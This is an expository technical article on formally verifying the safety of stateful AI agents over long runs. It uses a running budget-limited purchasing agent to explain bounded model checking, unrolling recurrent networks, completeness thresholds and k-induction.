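# Verifying properties of stateful agents over long horizons

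## Agents as systems with state

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every situation its description allows, including situations that nobody thought to test. Engineers have used it on computer chips and safety-critical software for decades, and researchers have extended it to neural networks in roughly the past ten years. Agents are harder to verify because they act repeatedly, and each observation is partly shaped by their earlier actions. A stateful agent also keeps information from one step to the next, such as a record of its past actions, and its choices depend on that information as well as on what it currently observes. It can therefore respond to the same surroundings differently at step 5 and step 5,000, and a property that held throughout the first hour can fail in the second.

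A proof about a stateful agent has to cover sequences of steps, and most methods need more computation for longer sequences. Many published guarantees therefore cover only a fixed number of steps, which leaves open whether the property still holds when the agent runs longer.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, describe the usual language-model agent as episodic, meaning that it receives a task, works on it with its tools, delivers an answer and resets. If both the agent's memory and the outside world start afresh for each task, a safety argument that covers one run covers them all. When an agent keeps its memory, its tasks form one long run. Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" when its behaviour depends on state from before the current task, even if it runs only once a day. They argue that the single-episode safety argument no longer holds for such an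 agent. Something the agent stored months earlier may cause harm even when the current prompt is clean and every tool call is authorised.

Single tasks are getting longer as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at abilities that bear on AI research and development. One of METR's measures is the task time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model completes tasks of that length half the time. It has grown roughly exponentially across models released since 2019. The horizon measures difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can run on its own, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.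 But METR also counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. In tasks that are long in this sense, later actions depend on memory.

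### States, transitions and runs

The standard model for such systems is a transition system. It consists of a set of states, the states a run may start in, and a rule that specifies which states can follow each state. A state has to include everything that determines what can happen next, so for an agent with memory it is a pair (x, h), where x is the condition of the environment and h is the agent's memory.

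*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes what happens in one step. The agent receives an observation of the environment's condition x, which may reveal only part of it. A function takes the observation and the memory h and returns an action and an updated memory h′. The environment then moves to a new condition x′, and the next state is (x′, h′). Formally, the agent's action may depend on every observation it has made, but the model doesn't need to carry the whole list because h represents what the agent has retained of it.

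The environment's part of the rule returns a set of possible next conditions, without probabilities at this stage, and a proof has to hold for all of them. The same method works for a language model, whose output varies from one call to the next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes transition systems whose states hold the agent's task state, memory and history of tool calls, with each state given labels such as "authenticated" or "budget_exceeded". Some verifiers include the language model in these systems as a non-deterministic oracle, meaning that the proof must hold for every output it might give.

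*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how much simpler the model is without memory. A program turns the current state of the environment into a prompt, the language model replies, and a parser extracts an action from the reply. The same state always produces the same action, so h is unnecessary. The verifier can incrementally build the set of states the agent reaches, following only the actions the language model picks. This stops working if the prompt includes a transcript, because two visits to the same x can then produce different prompts.

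A run is a sequence of states that starts in an allowed initial state and follows the transition rule at each step. A state is reachable if it appears in some run.

### A purchasing agent

For example, a purchasing agent might have a total budget of 100. Its state is (s, m), where s is the true spend and m is the spend the agent remembers. Both start at 0, and m always lies between 0 and 100. At each step the agent proposes a whole number p from 0 to 10, the price of its next purchase. If m + p is at most 100, the agent makes the purchase, which adds p to both s and m. Otherwise it buys nothing and the state doesn't change. The agent may choose p by any method, such as a neural network, a language model or a die roll. The property to prove is that s never exceeds 100.

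In one run, the agent starts at (0, 0) and proposes 10. Since 0 + 10 is within the limit, it buys, and the state becomes (10, 10). It then proposes 4. Since 10 + 4 is also within the limit, it buys again, and the state becomes (14, 14). It next proposes 9, and the state becomes (23, 23).

So (23, 23) is a reachable state. The pair (60, 20) is also a state, because the definition of a state does not tie s to m. Whether any run reaches (60, 20) depends on the transition rule, and a verifier has to establish the answer before relying on it.

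### Safety, liveness and step limits

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to refute it. For example, "the true spend never exceeds 100" is a safety property because a run that reaches s = 101 refutes it, whatever the agent does afterwards.

A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, and only an infinite run can refute it. For example, no finite run can refute "the agent eventually buys something", because an agent that has always proposed 0 might propose 7 next. Only a run in which it proposes 0 forever refutes the claim.

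That idle agent also never exceeds its budget, so a safety proof alone is little evidence that an agent is useful. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for planning and runtime enforcement in language-model agents, specifies safety and usefulness separately. Its safety specifications apply to the agent's trace, the ordered list of its tool calls with their arguments and results. A condition on the final state of the environment determines whether the work was useful, for instance whether the right reservation was cancelled and the customer got the correct refund.

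Properties also differ in how much of a run they cover. A bounded property covers a fixed number of steps, as in "the spend stays at or below 100 for the first 20 steps". An unbounded property covers runs of any length, as in "the spend never exceeds 100". An unbounded safety claim amounts to infinitely many bounded ones, one for each number of steps, so a proof of the 20-step claim doesn't cover step 21. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the agent buys something within 20 steps" is a safety property because twenty proposals of 0 refute it.

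Hosseini and colleagues write such claims in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "at the next step", "always", "at some point" and "until". A formula is bounded if it covers only a fixed number of next steps, and unbounded if it contains an "always" or "at some point" with no step limit. The operators can be nested to express mixed claims such as stability, where an agent must reach its target and then stay there.

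### Why a check of single decisions is not enough

Most available tools for verifying neural policies check one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and judge it the most mature part of the field. Only three entries in their tool comparison deal with more than one step.

Their example is a robot that steers by lidar, a laser range sensor, and chooses between going forward, left and right. With an obstacle directly ahead, the check tests whether any sensor reading within the expected noise would make the policy choose forward. A policy that passes will not drive into that obstacle from that position. But the check leaves out the environment, so it can't show where the robot will be ten moves later. Each left turn might be harmless while a series of them takes the robot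 into a corner where every move is a collision. Marzari and colleagues note that, more generally, a policy can be robust at every time step and still violate safety over a long horizon, because small errors compound. A policy's actions also affect its later inputs, so testers cannot treat those inputs as draws from a fixed distribution. The claim about runs is that no run from any allowed start ever reaches a collision, which depends on both the policy and the environment.

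Some rules cannot be checked by looking at a single action. *Soteria* uses one that requires every cancellation of a reservation to come after a lookup of the same reservation. The cancel command looks the same whether the run follows the rule or breaks it. In other cases, a single action is enough to make a run unsafe. *AutoSpec* (2026) treats each agent session as a trace and labels it safe or unsafe. In one of its examples, a session is unsafe if the agent deletes the folder that holds the user's login keys.

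A rule about the order of actions can become a rule about states if the state includes the relevant history. For example, if the state includes a list of the reservations the agent has looked up, the rule "look up a reservation before cancelling it" becomes "never cancel a reservation that is not on the list." Verifiers do this systematically by translating a temporal formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far a run has progressed through a pattern, and running it alongside the system. According to Marzari and colleagues, the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

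The purchasing agent is a small example of the same gap. Every purchase passes its test by construction, but the test is on m and the property is about s, so the test alone proves nothing about the total. Reasoning about single steps can support a claim about whole runs, but only if it accounts for both the environment and the policy and covers every state in a set that no step leaves.

### Where the memory sits

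Memory is whatever an agent carries from one step to the next, and it takes several forms. A recurrent neural network has a hidden state, a fixed-length vector that it recomputes at every step. A sliding window holds a fixed number of the most recent inputs. A growing transcript keeps everything, so a language model choosing its next action sees the whole conversation and the output of every tool call. A summary replaces the older part of a transcript with a shorter text, often written by the model itself. An external store, such as a database the agent can search, lies outside the prompt and can last from one session to the next. An agent can also leave notes in its environment, such as in a file in a code repository, and read them later.

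These forms affect a proof differently, mainly because they differ in how large h can get and how much of the past it loses. Notes kept in the environment can be counted as part of either h or x. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classes edits to a software repository or a shared memory buffer as actions on the environment, which would put the notes in x. Either choice works mathematically, as long as the state includes the notes. If other agents or users can alter a file between two steps, the transition rule has to allow for their edits.

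Ding and colleagues go further and include records that few people would call memory: permissions, credentials, lists of open commitments, and the triggers that activate an agent. A cached credential, for example, can grant access long after the user meant it to expire. These records are easy to leave out of the model, but by the definition of a state they all belong in it, because they help determine what can happen next.

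### What a solver's answer means

A verifier uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints, for the hard part of its work. The constraints usually describe a violation. For the robot, they describe the range of sensor readings, the arithmetic of the neural network, and the condition that "forward" gets the highest score. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these, they give a counterexample, a reading at which the policy drives the robot into the obstacle, and an engineer can replay it. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the policy is safe for every reading in the range, even though there are too many readings to test individually.

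A query about a run works the same way, except that each step gets its own copy of the variables (called unrolling) and a counterexample is a whole run. A counterexample to a liveness property must be infinite, but the solver can represent it as a finite path that ends in a loop. The solver may also run out of time. Even the single-decision query is NP-hard for the common kinds of neural network, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

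A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless, while one that always answers "proved" is complete but dangerous because it also accepts false properties.

Hosseini and colleagues offer two methods for verifying bounded properties. The first, bound propagation through time, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the environment and the memory, and updates these limits one step at a time. The limits always contain the true values, but usually contain impossible ones too. The method returns "true" if the property holds across the whole range, and "unknown" otherwise. It is fast and sound but incomplete. The second method writes the same question as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be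 whole numbers. This form can represent a piecewise-linear network exactly, so the method is both sound and complete.

Widened ranges cause particular trouble when the agent has memory. Marzari and colleagues point out that the hidden states a recurrent network can reach form a complicated set that depends on the policy, and that standard approximations include hidden states that no actual history would produce. The verifier may then report a counterexample that cannot happen, or fail to prove that a safe policy is safe.

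Soundness is also relative to the model. Suppose a colleague can spend from the purchasing agent's budget, but the transition rule omits the colleague's spending. A sound proof that s never exceeds 100 would hold for the model, but actual spending from the bank account could still exceed 100. Most methods for neural policies assume that the verifier knows the environment's dynamics or can approximate them accurately, which is a strong assumption for an agent acting on the internet.

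For systems built from piecewise-linear parts, Hosseini and colleagues prove that bounded verification, which checks a property up to a step limit, is decidable. This means that some procedure always finishes with the right answer in principle, though the computation it needs depends on the limit. They also show that verification without a step limit is undecidable in general, so no procedure can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every such system. Faster solvers cannot change this, and anyone who wants a guarantee without a step limit must accept that the method will sometimes give no answer.

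## Unrolling a run step by step

Bounded model checking searches for a run of at most k steps that violates a property. It unrolls the run by giving a solver one copy of the transition rule for each of the k steps. Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell report in *On the Magnitude of Completeness Thresholds in Bounded Model Checking* that within three or four years of its introduction, the method had almost entirely replaced the hardware industry's earlier one, which stored whole sets of states as decision diagrams. Bounded model checking is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none is inconclusive, since a bug may take more than k steps to appear.

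### The formula

Let q₀, q₁, …, q_k be the successive states of a run. I(q) means that q is an allowed start, T(q, q′) that the transition rule lets q′ follow q, and P(q) that the property holds in q. For the claim that P always holds, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, give the formula

I(q₀) ∧ T(q₀, q₁) ∧ … ∧ T(q_{k−1}, q_k) ∧ (¬P(q₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(q_k))

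where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Everything before the bracket describes the runs of k steps, and the bracket requires at least one of their states to break the property.

For the purchasing agent with k = 2, the unknowns are the two proposals and the values of s and m at each point in the run. The constraints set s and m to 0 at the start, limit each proposal to a whole number from 0 to 10, apply the purchase rule twice, and require s to exceed 100 at some point. No values satisfy all these constraints, because two purchases add at most 20 to s.

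If the solver finds a solution, it is a complete run that breaks the property, so the "always" claim is false. If the solver shows that there is no solution, the property holds for the first k steps but could still fail at step k + 1. Suppose a programmer deletes the budget test, so that the agent buys whatever it proposes. Ten purchases at the top price bring total spending to exactly 100, so a 10-step check finds no violation, just as it finds none for the original agent, which never overspends. The solver first finds a violation by the modified agent at k = 11.

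Engineers usually start with a small number of steps, k, and raise it until the solver finds an error or runs out of time or memory. They can also stop once k reaches a number known to be enough to reveal any error.

### Turning a recurrent network into a feed-forward one

When the agent is a neural network, T has to include the network's arithmetic. Most verification tools were written for feed-forward networks, which pass their input through a series of layers once and keep nothing. A recurrent network also uses its previous hidden state. At step t it computes

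h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

where x_t is the current input, W and U are fixed tables of weights, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. A final set of weights turns the hidden state into an action.

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) removes the recurrence by copying the layer once per time step. The first copy computes h₁ from x₁, the second computes h₂ from h₁ and x₂, and so on, all with the same weights W and U. The paper proves that this unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every input sequence of the chosen length. A tool for feed-forward networks can then check the unrolled network.

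The new network is at least k times as large as the recurrent layer, and usually larger, because it needs extra units to carry later inputs forward until they are used. In one version of the construction, the first layer multiplies every input by U, and extra units carry the results unchanged to the steps that need them. For four inputs and a recurrent layer of three units, the layers have 12, 9, 6 and 3 units, a total of 30, compared with 12 for four plain copies. In general, this version is k(k + 1)/2 times as large as the recurrent layer, which is 55 times for ten steps and 5,050 times for a hundred. A second version carries the raw inputs forward instead. It needs 24 units in the same example, because each input has only two numbers.

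Unrolling also increases the number of cases the verifier may have to consider. A ReLU unit outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input through. The verifier records which case applies with a 0-1 variable for each unit at each step, which turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program. With n units and k steps, there are nk such variables and up to 2^(nk) combinations of cases. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them individually, but the worst case, which is exponential in the size of the network for a single decision, is now exponential in the number of steps as well.

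In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) give the hidden state its own variables at each step and add constraints that tie them to the previous step's variables, instead of building the feed-forward network. This takes fewer variables than unrolling the network, and the same encoding works for any number of steps, whereas an unrolled network fits only one length. The encoding still unrolls the run, with a new set of 0-or-1 choices at every step.

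### Ranges and exact encodings

Hosseini and colleagues extend the 2023 encoding to several agents that share an environment. Each agent has its own observations and memory, and the environment's next state depends on all the agents' actions. A single function e describes the agents and the environment together, mapping the joint state (x, h), where h collects all the memories, to the set of states that can follow it. If R₀ is the set of allowed starting states, then R₁ = e(R₀) contains every state the system can be in after one step, R₂ = e(R₁) every state after two, and so on.

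They require every part of the system to be piecewise linear, meaning that a finite number of linear inequalities and 0-or-1 choices describe it exactly. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, but the physics of their test environments involves sines and cosines, so they replace it with a piecewise-linear approximation. Their proofs are about the approximation and carry over to the original environment only if the approximation allows everything the original can do.

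A basic query in this system is whether a linear inequality such as c·x ≤ d holds after exactly t steps. Computing R_t exactly takes a lot of computation. Bound propagation through time instead keeps lower and upper limits that form a box around R_t. These boxes tend to get looser as t grows, as a small example from the paper shows.

The example is a recurrent network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. At each step it computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), then updates its memory z to ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z). The memory starts at 0 and stays there, because y₁ can never be larger than y₂. Bound propagation bounds y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, but treats the two as independent. It therefore allows y₁ = 1 together with y₂ = 0, which no input produces, and its upper limit on z rises by 1 at each step. The method can prove that z ≤ 2 after two steps, but after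 three the limit is 3 and it returns "unknown".

The error has two sources. Each step discards information about how the variables depend on each other, which adds some impossible values, and the next step then treats those values as possible starting points. A system that pulls nearby states together can shrink the old error faster than new error builds up, but a memory that keeps a running total retains all of the old error. Marzari and colleagues describe error growing in the same way as the time horizon lengthens, in a method that tracks a neural controller and a physical system together. The usual remedy is to split the starting region into smaller pieces and check each one separately, which takes more time.

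The purchasing agent's memory keeps a running total of its spending. After 10 steps, the box allows s and m to each take any value from 0 to 100 and no longer requires them to be equal. It therefore contains the state (100, 0), in which the agent has spent its whole budget but its memory shows a total of 0. From there a purchase of 10 passes the test, so the upper limit on s rises to 110 at step 11. Bound propagation therefore proves the budget claim for the first 10 steps but fails at step 11, even though the claim holds at every step.

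The exact method keeps the dependencies by putting the variables and constraints of all t steps into one mixed-integer program. The solver finds the largest value that c·x can take after t steps, and the method compares that value with d. In the small network, it finds that z is 0.

Hosseini and colleagues use bound propagation to simplify the exact program, a technique known as adaptive splitting. If the box rules out negative inputs to a ReLU unit, the unit always passes its input through, and the program doesn't need a 0-or-1 variable for it. In the example, x₁ + x₂ always lies between 0 and 2, so y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂. Their software tries bound propagation alone first, and solves the exact program only if the answer is "unknown".

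### What ten steps cost

They compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags while wind pushes it around. The agent had two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The query was whether the craft's tilt stays below a given angle after exactly t steps, whatever the wind does. They tried limits of 6, 9 and 18 degrees and stopped any query that took more than 10,000 seconds. The runtimes in seconds for the 6-degree limit were:

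| Steps | RNSVerify, by Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,729 | 49 | 33 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 6 | timeout | 93 | 73 |
| 8 | timeout | 336 | 193 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392 | 396 |

The largest improvement came in 2023, when the encoding stopped building an unrolled network, which cut the time at 5 steps by a factor of about 110. The 2025 additions help most in the first few steps, where bound propagation alone answers the query almost instantly. From step 4 onwards, the boxes are too loose to settle the query, so the exact program has to be solved. Hosseini and colleagues report a speed-up of around an order of magnitude over the 2023 method at larger step counts, but their own runtimes at 10 steps differ by a factor of 3.5 to 4, depending on the angle.

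Each query covers a single time step, so a guarantee for all of the first ten steps needs ten queries, which together took about 18 minutes at the 6-degree limit. Between steps 5 and 10, the time per query rose almost eightfold, or by about half with each added step. If that rate continued, the query for step 18 would exceed the 10,000-second time limit, and the query for step 100 would take longer than the age of the universe. Six measurements are weak evidence for such an extrapolation, but the same paper reported nearly exponential growth in a second environment, where two or four agents move towards landmarks for up to nine steps.

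The network is also tiny by current standards. Its 64 recurrent units contribute up to 640 of the 0-or-1 choices over ten steps, and a language model has far more units. Most language models are also transformers, and Marzari and colleagues point out that the attention and softmax operations in transformers are not piecewise linear. The exact encoding therefore doesn't cover them.

### Loops that refute "eventually"

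Unrolling can sometimes settle a claim that something eventually happens. If the solver shows that every run reaches the goal within k steps, this proves the claim for runs of any length. Refuting the claim is harder, because a counterexample has to be an infinite run.

The standard solution is a lasso, a finite path whose last state equals one of its earlier states. The transition rule allows the steps between the two visits, so a run can repeat them forever. If no state on the path satisfies the goal, this infinite run never reaches it. To search for lassos, Clarke and colleagues add to the formula the condition that the last state, q_k, equals some earlier state q_l.

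For example, the purchasing agent can start at (0, 0), propose 0, and return to (0, 0) in one step. This loop refutes "the agent eventually buys something". The whole state has to repeat, including the memory, so a robot that returns to the same spot with a different memory hasn't completed a lasso.

Hosseini and colleagues define a lasso correctly, but their procedure for finding one, Algorithm 3, tests for a weaker condition. It computes the set of states the system can be in after each number of steps, keeping only the states where the goal hasn't happened. If the sets for two different steps share a state, it reports a lasso and marks the "eventually" claim as false. They assert in their proof that a single run visits the shared state twice, but the two visits can belong to different runs.

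A system with one number x shows the error. At each step x becomes x + 1, and a run may start at 0 or at 1. The claim is that x eventually reaches 5, which is true of both runs. The set for step 0 is {0, 1} and the set for step 1 is {1, 2}. They share the state 1, so Algorithm 3 returns "false". But the two runs are in state 1 at different steps, and neither run ever repeats a state.

The problem remains even with a single starting state if the system has choices. Suppose the purchasing agent must propose at least 1. Its spend eventually reaches 91, because any proposal passes the budget test while the spend is 90 or less, and each purchase adds at least 1. But the agent has spent between 1 and 10 after one step, and between 2 and 20 after two. These sets overlap, so the algorithm would wrongly return false for "the spend eventually reaches 91".

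The procedure and its proof are the same in the conference paper and the longer version. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the procedure with bound propagation, because the resulting boxes might overlap only in impossible states, but the sets in both examples above are exact, so this warning does not apply to them. The repair is simple because their exact program already has separate variables for every step of a single run. Adding the constraint that the state at step t equals the state at some earlier step gives the standard search.

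The error can only produce false alarms, because Algorithm 3 never returns "true" and so can't certify an agent that fails. But the paper uses Algorithm 3 to check whether a pendulum always reaches an upright position, and any "false" verdicts there need rechecking. The same goes for the paper's method of refuting "until" claims, which relies on the same search. The Lunar Lander results don't use that search.

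### When a bounded check is enough

For any system with finitely many states, there is a number of steps such that if no violation occurs within them, none ever will. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues call this number the completeness threshold in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*. Finding the smallest threshold is no easier than deciding whether the property holds, because it is 0 if the property is true and the length of the shortest violating run if it is false. Researchers therefore look for a larger threshold that they can compute from the system's structure.

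For a claim that P always holds, the relevant measure is the diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two reachable states. The initialised diameter, which counts only paths from an allowed start, is enough here. If a bad state is reachable, some path reaches it within that many steps. Clarke and colleagues state the result for simple "always" claims and say they believe it extends to all safety properties.

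The purchasing agent adds every purchase to both s and m, so its reachable states are (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (100, 100). The furthest state, (100, 100), takes ten purchases of 10 to reach, so the initialised diameter is 10 and a 10-step check proves that the agent never overspends. Even bound propagation is enough here, since it succeeds up to step 10 and later steps don't need checking. The agent without a budget test passes the same 10-step check, but its spend can grow without limit, so it has no finite diameter and the check covers only the first 10 steps.

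An "eventually" claim needs a longer search because a run that violates it by avoiding the goal may take many steps before repeating a state. The measure here is the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice. For the purchasing agent it is 100 steps, since the agent can buy one unit at a time and pass through all 101 states.

The shorter number is too small for the agent that must propose at least 1. After 10 steps, this agent might have spent only 10, without entering a loop or reaching the goal of 91. A solver has to unroll 91 steps to show that every run has reached the goal. For more complicated claims, Clarke and colleagues combine the system with an automaton that recognises violations and calculate the threshold from the diameters of the combination. Bundala and colleagues show that, for some specifications, this threshold grows exponentially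 with the recurrence diameter of the system alone.

A threshold is useful only if finding it takes little computation. In the purchasing example, listing the reachable states already shows that none exceeds 100, so the solver adds nothing. Finding the diameter of a large system is itself hard. The recurrence diameter is never smaller than the diameter, so it is a safe substitute, and an ordinary solver can find it by searching for longer and longer paths without repeated states. But using it in the purchasing example would mean checking 100 steps instead of 10. Clarke and colleagues devised a more compact encoding of this search, which was faster on an artificial test for paths of more than about 60 steps. They couldn't find an industrial circuit to demonstrate it on, because none had a diameter long enough for the new encoding to help and short enough for bounded model checking to be feasible.

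Thresholds can also be very large. A system with n bits of state can have 2^n states, and a path may pass through most of them, so the number of copies of the transition rule can be exponential in n. The solver's time can in turn be exponential in the number of copies. Other model checking methods avoid one of these exponentials by recording which states they have visited. Bounded model checking keeps no such record, so it may re-examine a state for every path that leads to it.

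Clarke and colleagues name counters as the main cause of very long repeat-free paths in hardware. Circuits without counters are often manageable, and in one set of designs about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20. An agent that tracks its spending contains a counter. With a budget of 1,000,000 and the same price limit, the purchasing agent's diameter becomes 100,000 and its recurrence diameter 1,000,000, although 20 bits can store the total.

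The agents that Hosseini and colleagues study have real numbers in their states, so the theorem about finite systems doesn't apply. There may be no number of steps that is enough to reach every reachable state, as with the system in which x keeps growing by 1. The paper gives no threshold for Lunar Lander, so its ten-step results don't cover later steps. Proving that the lander never tilts too far would require an argument about the steps after the last one the solver checked. One such argument is k-induction, which reuses the k copies of the transition rule and can succeed at a much smaller k than the threshold, though in the worst case it needs just as many steps.

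## k-induction and agents with a fixed window of memory

k-induction adds a second query to the bounded check, which asks whether k safe states in a row can ever lead to an unsafe one. If they can't, a run whose first k states are safe stays safe for ever. In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000), Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck set out the method and used it on circuit designs. Gurfinkel and Ivrii, in *K-Induction without Unrolling*, describe it as the first successful technique for checking runs of unlimited length with a SAT solver, a program that solves true-or-false constraints.

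### The base case and the step case

With I for the allowed starts, T for the transition rule and P for the property, as before, the base case asks the solver for a solution to

I(q₀) ∧ T(q₀, q₁) ∧ … ∧ T(q_{k−2}, q_{k−1}) ∧ (¬P(q₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(q_{k−1}))

This is an ordinary bounded check of the first k states of every run. The step case asks for a solution to

P(q₀) ∧ T(q₀, q₁) ∧ P(q₁) ∧ … ∧ P(q_{k−1}) ∧ T(q_{k−1}, q_k) ∧ ¬P(q_k)

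A solution to the step formula is a path of k safe states followed by an unsafe one. The formula doesn't contain I, so the path may begin in any state, including one that no run reaches.

If neither formula has a solution, the property holds in every run, however long. Suppose instead that some run reached an unsafe state, and let q_n be the first. By the base case, the first k states of the run are safe, so at least k states come before q_n. The k states just before q_n are safe because q_n is the first unsafe state. Followed by q_n, they would be a solution to the step formula, which has none.

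A solution to the base case is a real violation, but a solution to the step case is inconclusive because the path may start in an unreachable state. The usual response is to raise k and try again, which requires a longer run of safe states before the violation.

Govind V K, Vizel and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolating Strong Induction*, give a small example where this works. A counter goes up by 1 at each tick and returns to 0 after reaching 64, and the claim is that it stays below 66. With k = 1, which is ordinary induction, the step case fails because the solver can start the counter at 65, which satisfies the claim, and the next value is 66. This is a false alarm, since the counter never reaches 65. With k = 2, the solver needs a safe state that leads to 65. None exists, because 64 leads to 0, so the step case succeeds.

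### A false memory that never goes away

The purchasing agent's false alarms do start from states that have predecessors. One starts at (100, 0), the state that made bound propagation fail, where the true spend s is 100 and the remembered spend m is 0. This state satisfies the claim, but any purchase from there passes the test and takes s above 100.

No run reaches (100, 0), but the step formula allows it as a starting point. From there, the agent can propose 0 for k − 1 steps, which gives k safe states in a row, and then buy something. This counterexample to the induction step exists for every k, so plain k-induction never proves the claim, even though a bounded check of 10 steps is enough to prove it.

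The step case fails because the solver can pair the environment with a memory that no real history would produce, not because of a flaw in the agent's decision rule. Marzari and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the hidden states of recurrent networks.

### Ruling out loops

Sheeran and colleagues repair the method by requiring every state on the path to be different. This rules out idling at (100, 0) without hiding any real violation. If an unsafe state is reachable, the shortest run that reaches one can't visit a state twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. The proof above therefore still works when the step case covers only loop-free paths.

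For a system with finitely many states, the repair also makes the method complete. A loop-free path can't contain more states than the system has. Once k reaches that number, the step formula has no solution, so the method always ends with either a proof or a real violation.

For the purchasing agent, the step case now succeeds, but only when it assumes 101 consecutive safe states. The longest false alarm starts at (1, 0), where the agent has forgotten one unit of spending. The agent then buys one unit at a time, passing through 100 different safe states from (1, 0) to (100, 99). The next purchase passes the test and takes it to (101, 100). A longer path is impossible because the agent can overspend only if its remembered spend is at least 1 below its true spend, and the remembered spend can rise by at most 100.

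So the smallest error in the memory is the hardest to rule out. The result is also no better than bounded checking up to the recurrence diameter, which is 100 steps for this agent. With a budget of 1,000,000, the step case would need 1,000,001 safe states.

The loop-free requirement adds an inequality for every pair of states on the path, so a path of 101 safe states needs 5,050 inequalities. Sheeran and colleagues name this as the limiting factor of their algorithm, although most of the circuits they had tried needed only a small k.

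They also propose stricter rules. One forbids shortcuts, so no state on the path may lead in one transition to a state two or more places later. For the purchasing agent, any two consecutive purchases must then total at least 11, because one purchase could replace a pair that totals 10 or less. The longest false alarm alternates purchases of 1 and 10, and reaches (101, 100) from (1, 0) in 19 steps. The strictest rule requires that no shorter path, even through other states, connects the two ends, which limits the false alarm to ten purchases of 10.

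| Rule for paths in the step case | Safe states needed for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| None | No number is enough |
| No repeated states | 101 |
| No repeated states and no one-step shortcuts | 20 |
| No shorter path between the two ends | 11 |

A plain SAT solver can handle the rule against one-step shortcuts. The strictest rule is harder because it is a claim about every alternative path, which a plain SAT query can't express directly. Sheeran and colleagues had tested only the rule against repeated states when they published.

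Even with the loop-free rule, k-induction may not succeed when a state contains real numbers, as it does for most neural agents. Suppose the purchasing agent could propose any price between 0 and 10, including fractions. The solver could start it at (95, 0), make any number of tiny purchases, and finish with a purchase of 10. Each purchase would lead to a different state, so the loop-free rule would not exclude these runs, and the step case would fail for every k. Knowing that s always equals m would exclude all these false alarms, but someone would have to find and prove that fact first.

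### How a window flushes out false memories

A sliding window of the last w observations limits how long a false memory can last. The step case may begin with any window, including one that contradicts the environment, but after w steps every observation in the window comes from the path. If k is w + 1, the agent therefore makes its last decision, the one that leads to q_k, with an accurate memory of the previous w steps.

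A variant of the purchasing agent shows the effect. It has a spending limit of 20 over any four consecutive steps instead of a lifetime budget. It remembers the prices it paid in the last three steps, counting 0 for a step without a purchase, and buys only if those three prices and the new one total at most 20. The state also includes the true prices from the last four steps, and the claim is that these never total more than 20.

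With k = 3, the step case fails. The solver starts the agent in a state where it has just paid 10 but its memory holds three zeros. The agent then pays 10, 0 and 10. Before the last purchase, its memory holds 0, 10 and 0, so the purchase passes the test even though the payments over the four steps total 30.

With k = 4, the false memory is gone by the last purchase. The agent then remembers the three most recent prices correctly, so it tests the true total and the step case succeeds. The proof doesn't need the loop-free rule, and it would succeed even if prices could be fractions.

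The difference arises because a running total carries an old error forward forever, while a window discards it after a fixed number of steps. But this forgetting also limits what the agent can do. An agent that remembers only the last three prices can't enforce a lifetime budget of 100, because it has no record of earlier purchases.

A window also doesn't guarantee that the step case will succeed. Flushing makes the memory match the path, but the path may still be one that no run follows. The environment can start in an unreachable state, such as one where a robot is inside a sealed room, and stay there. The agent also makes its first few decisions with a partly false memory, and those decisions can take the environment into a state it would never otherwise reach. In either case, k may have to be much larger than w + 1, or no k may be enough.

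The whole memory has to fit in the window, too. If the agent also keeps a running total or a file of notes, a false entry can remain there indefinitely. A growing transcript never drops anything, and a recurrent network's hidden state doesn't have to lose old information after any fixed number of steps.

### What longer windows cost

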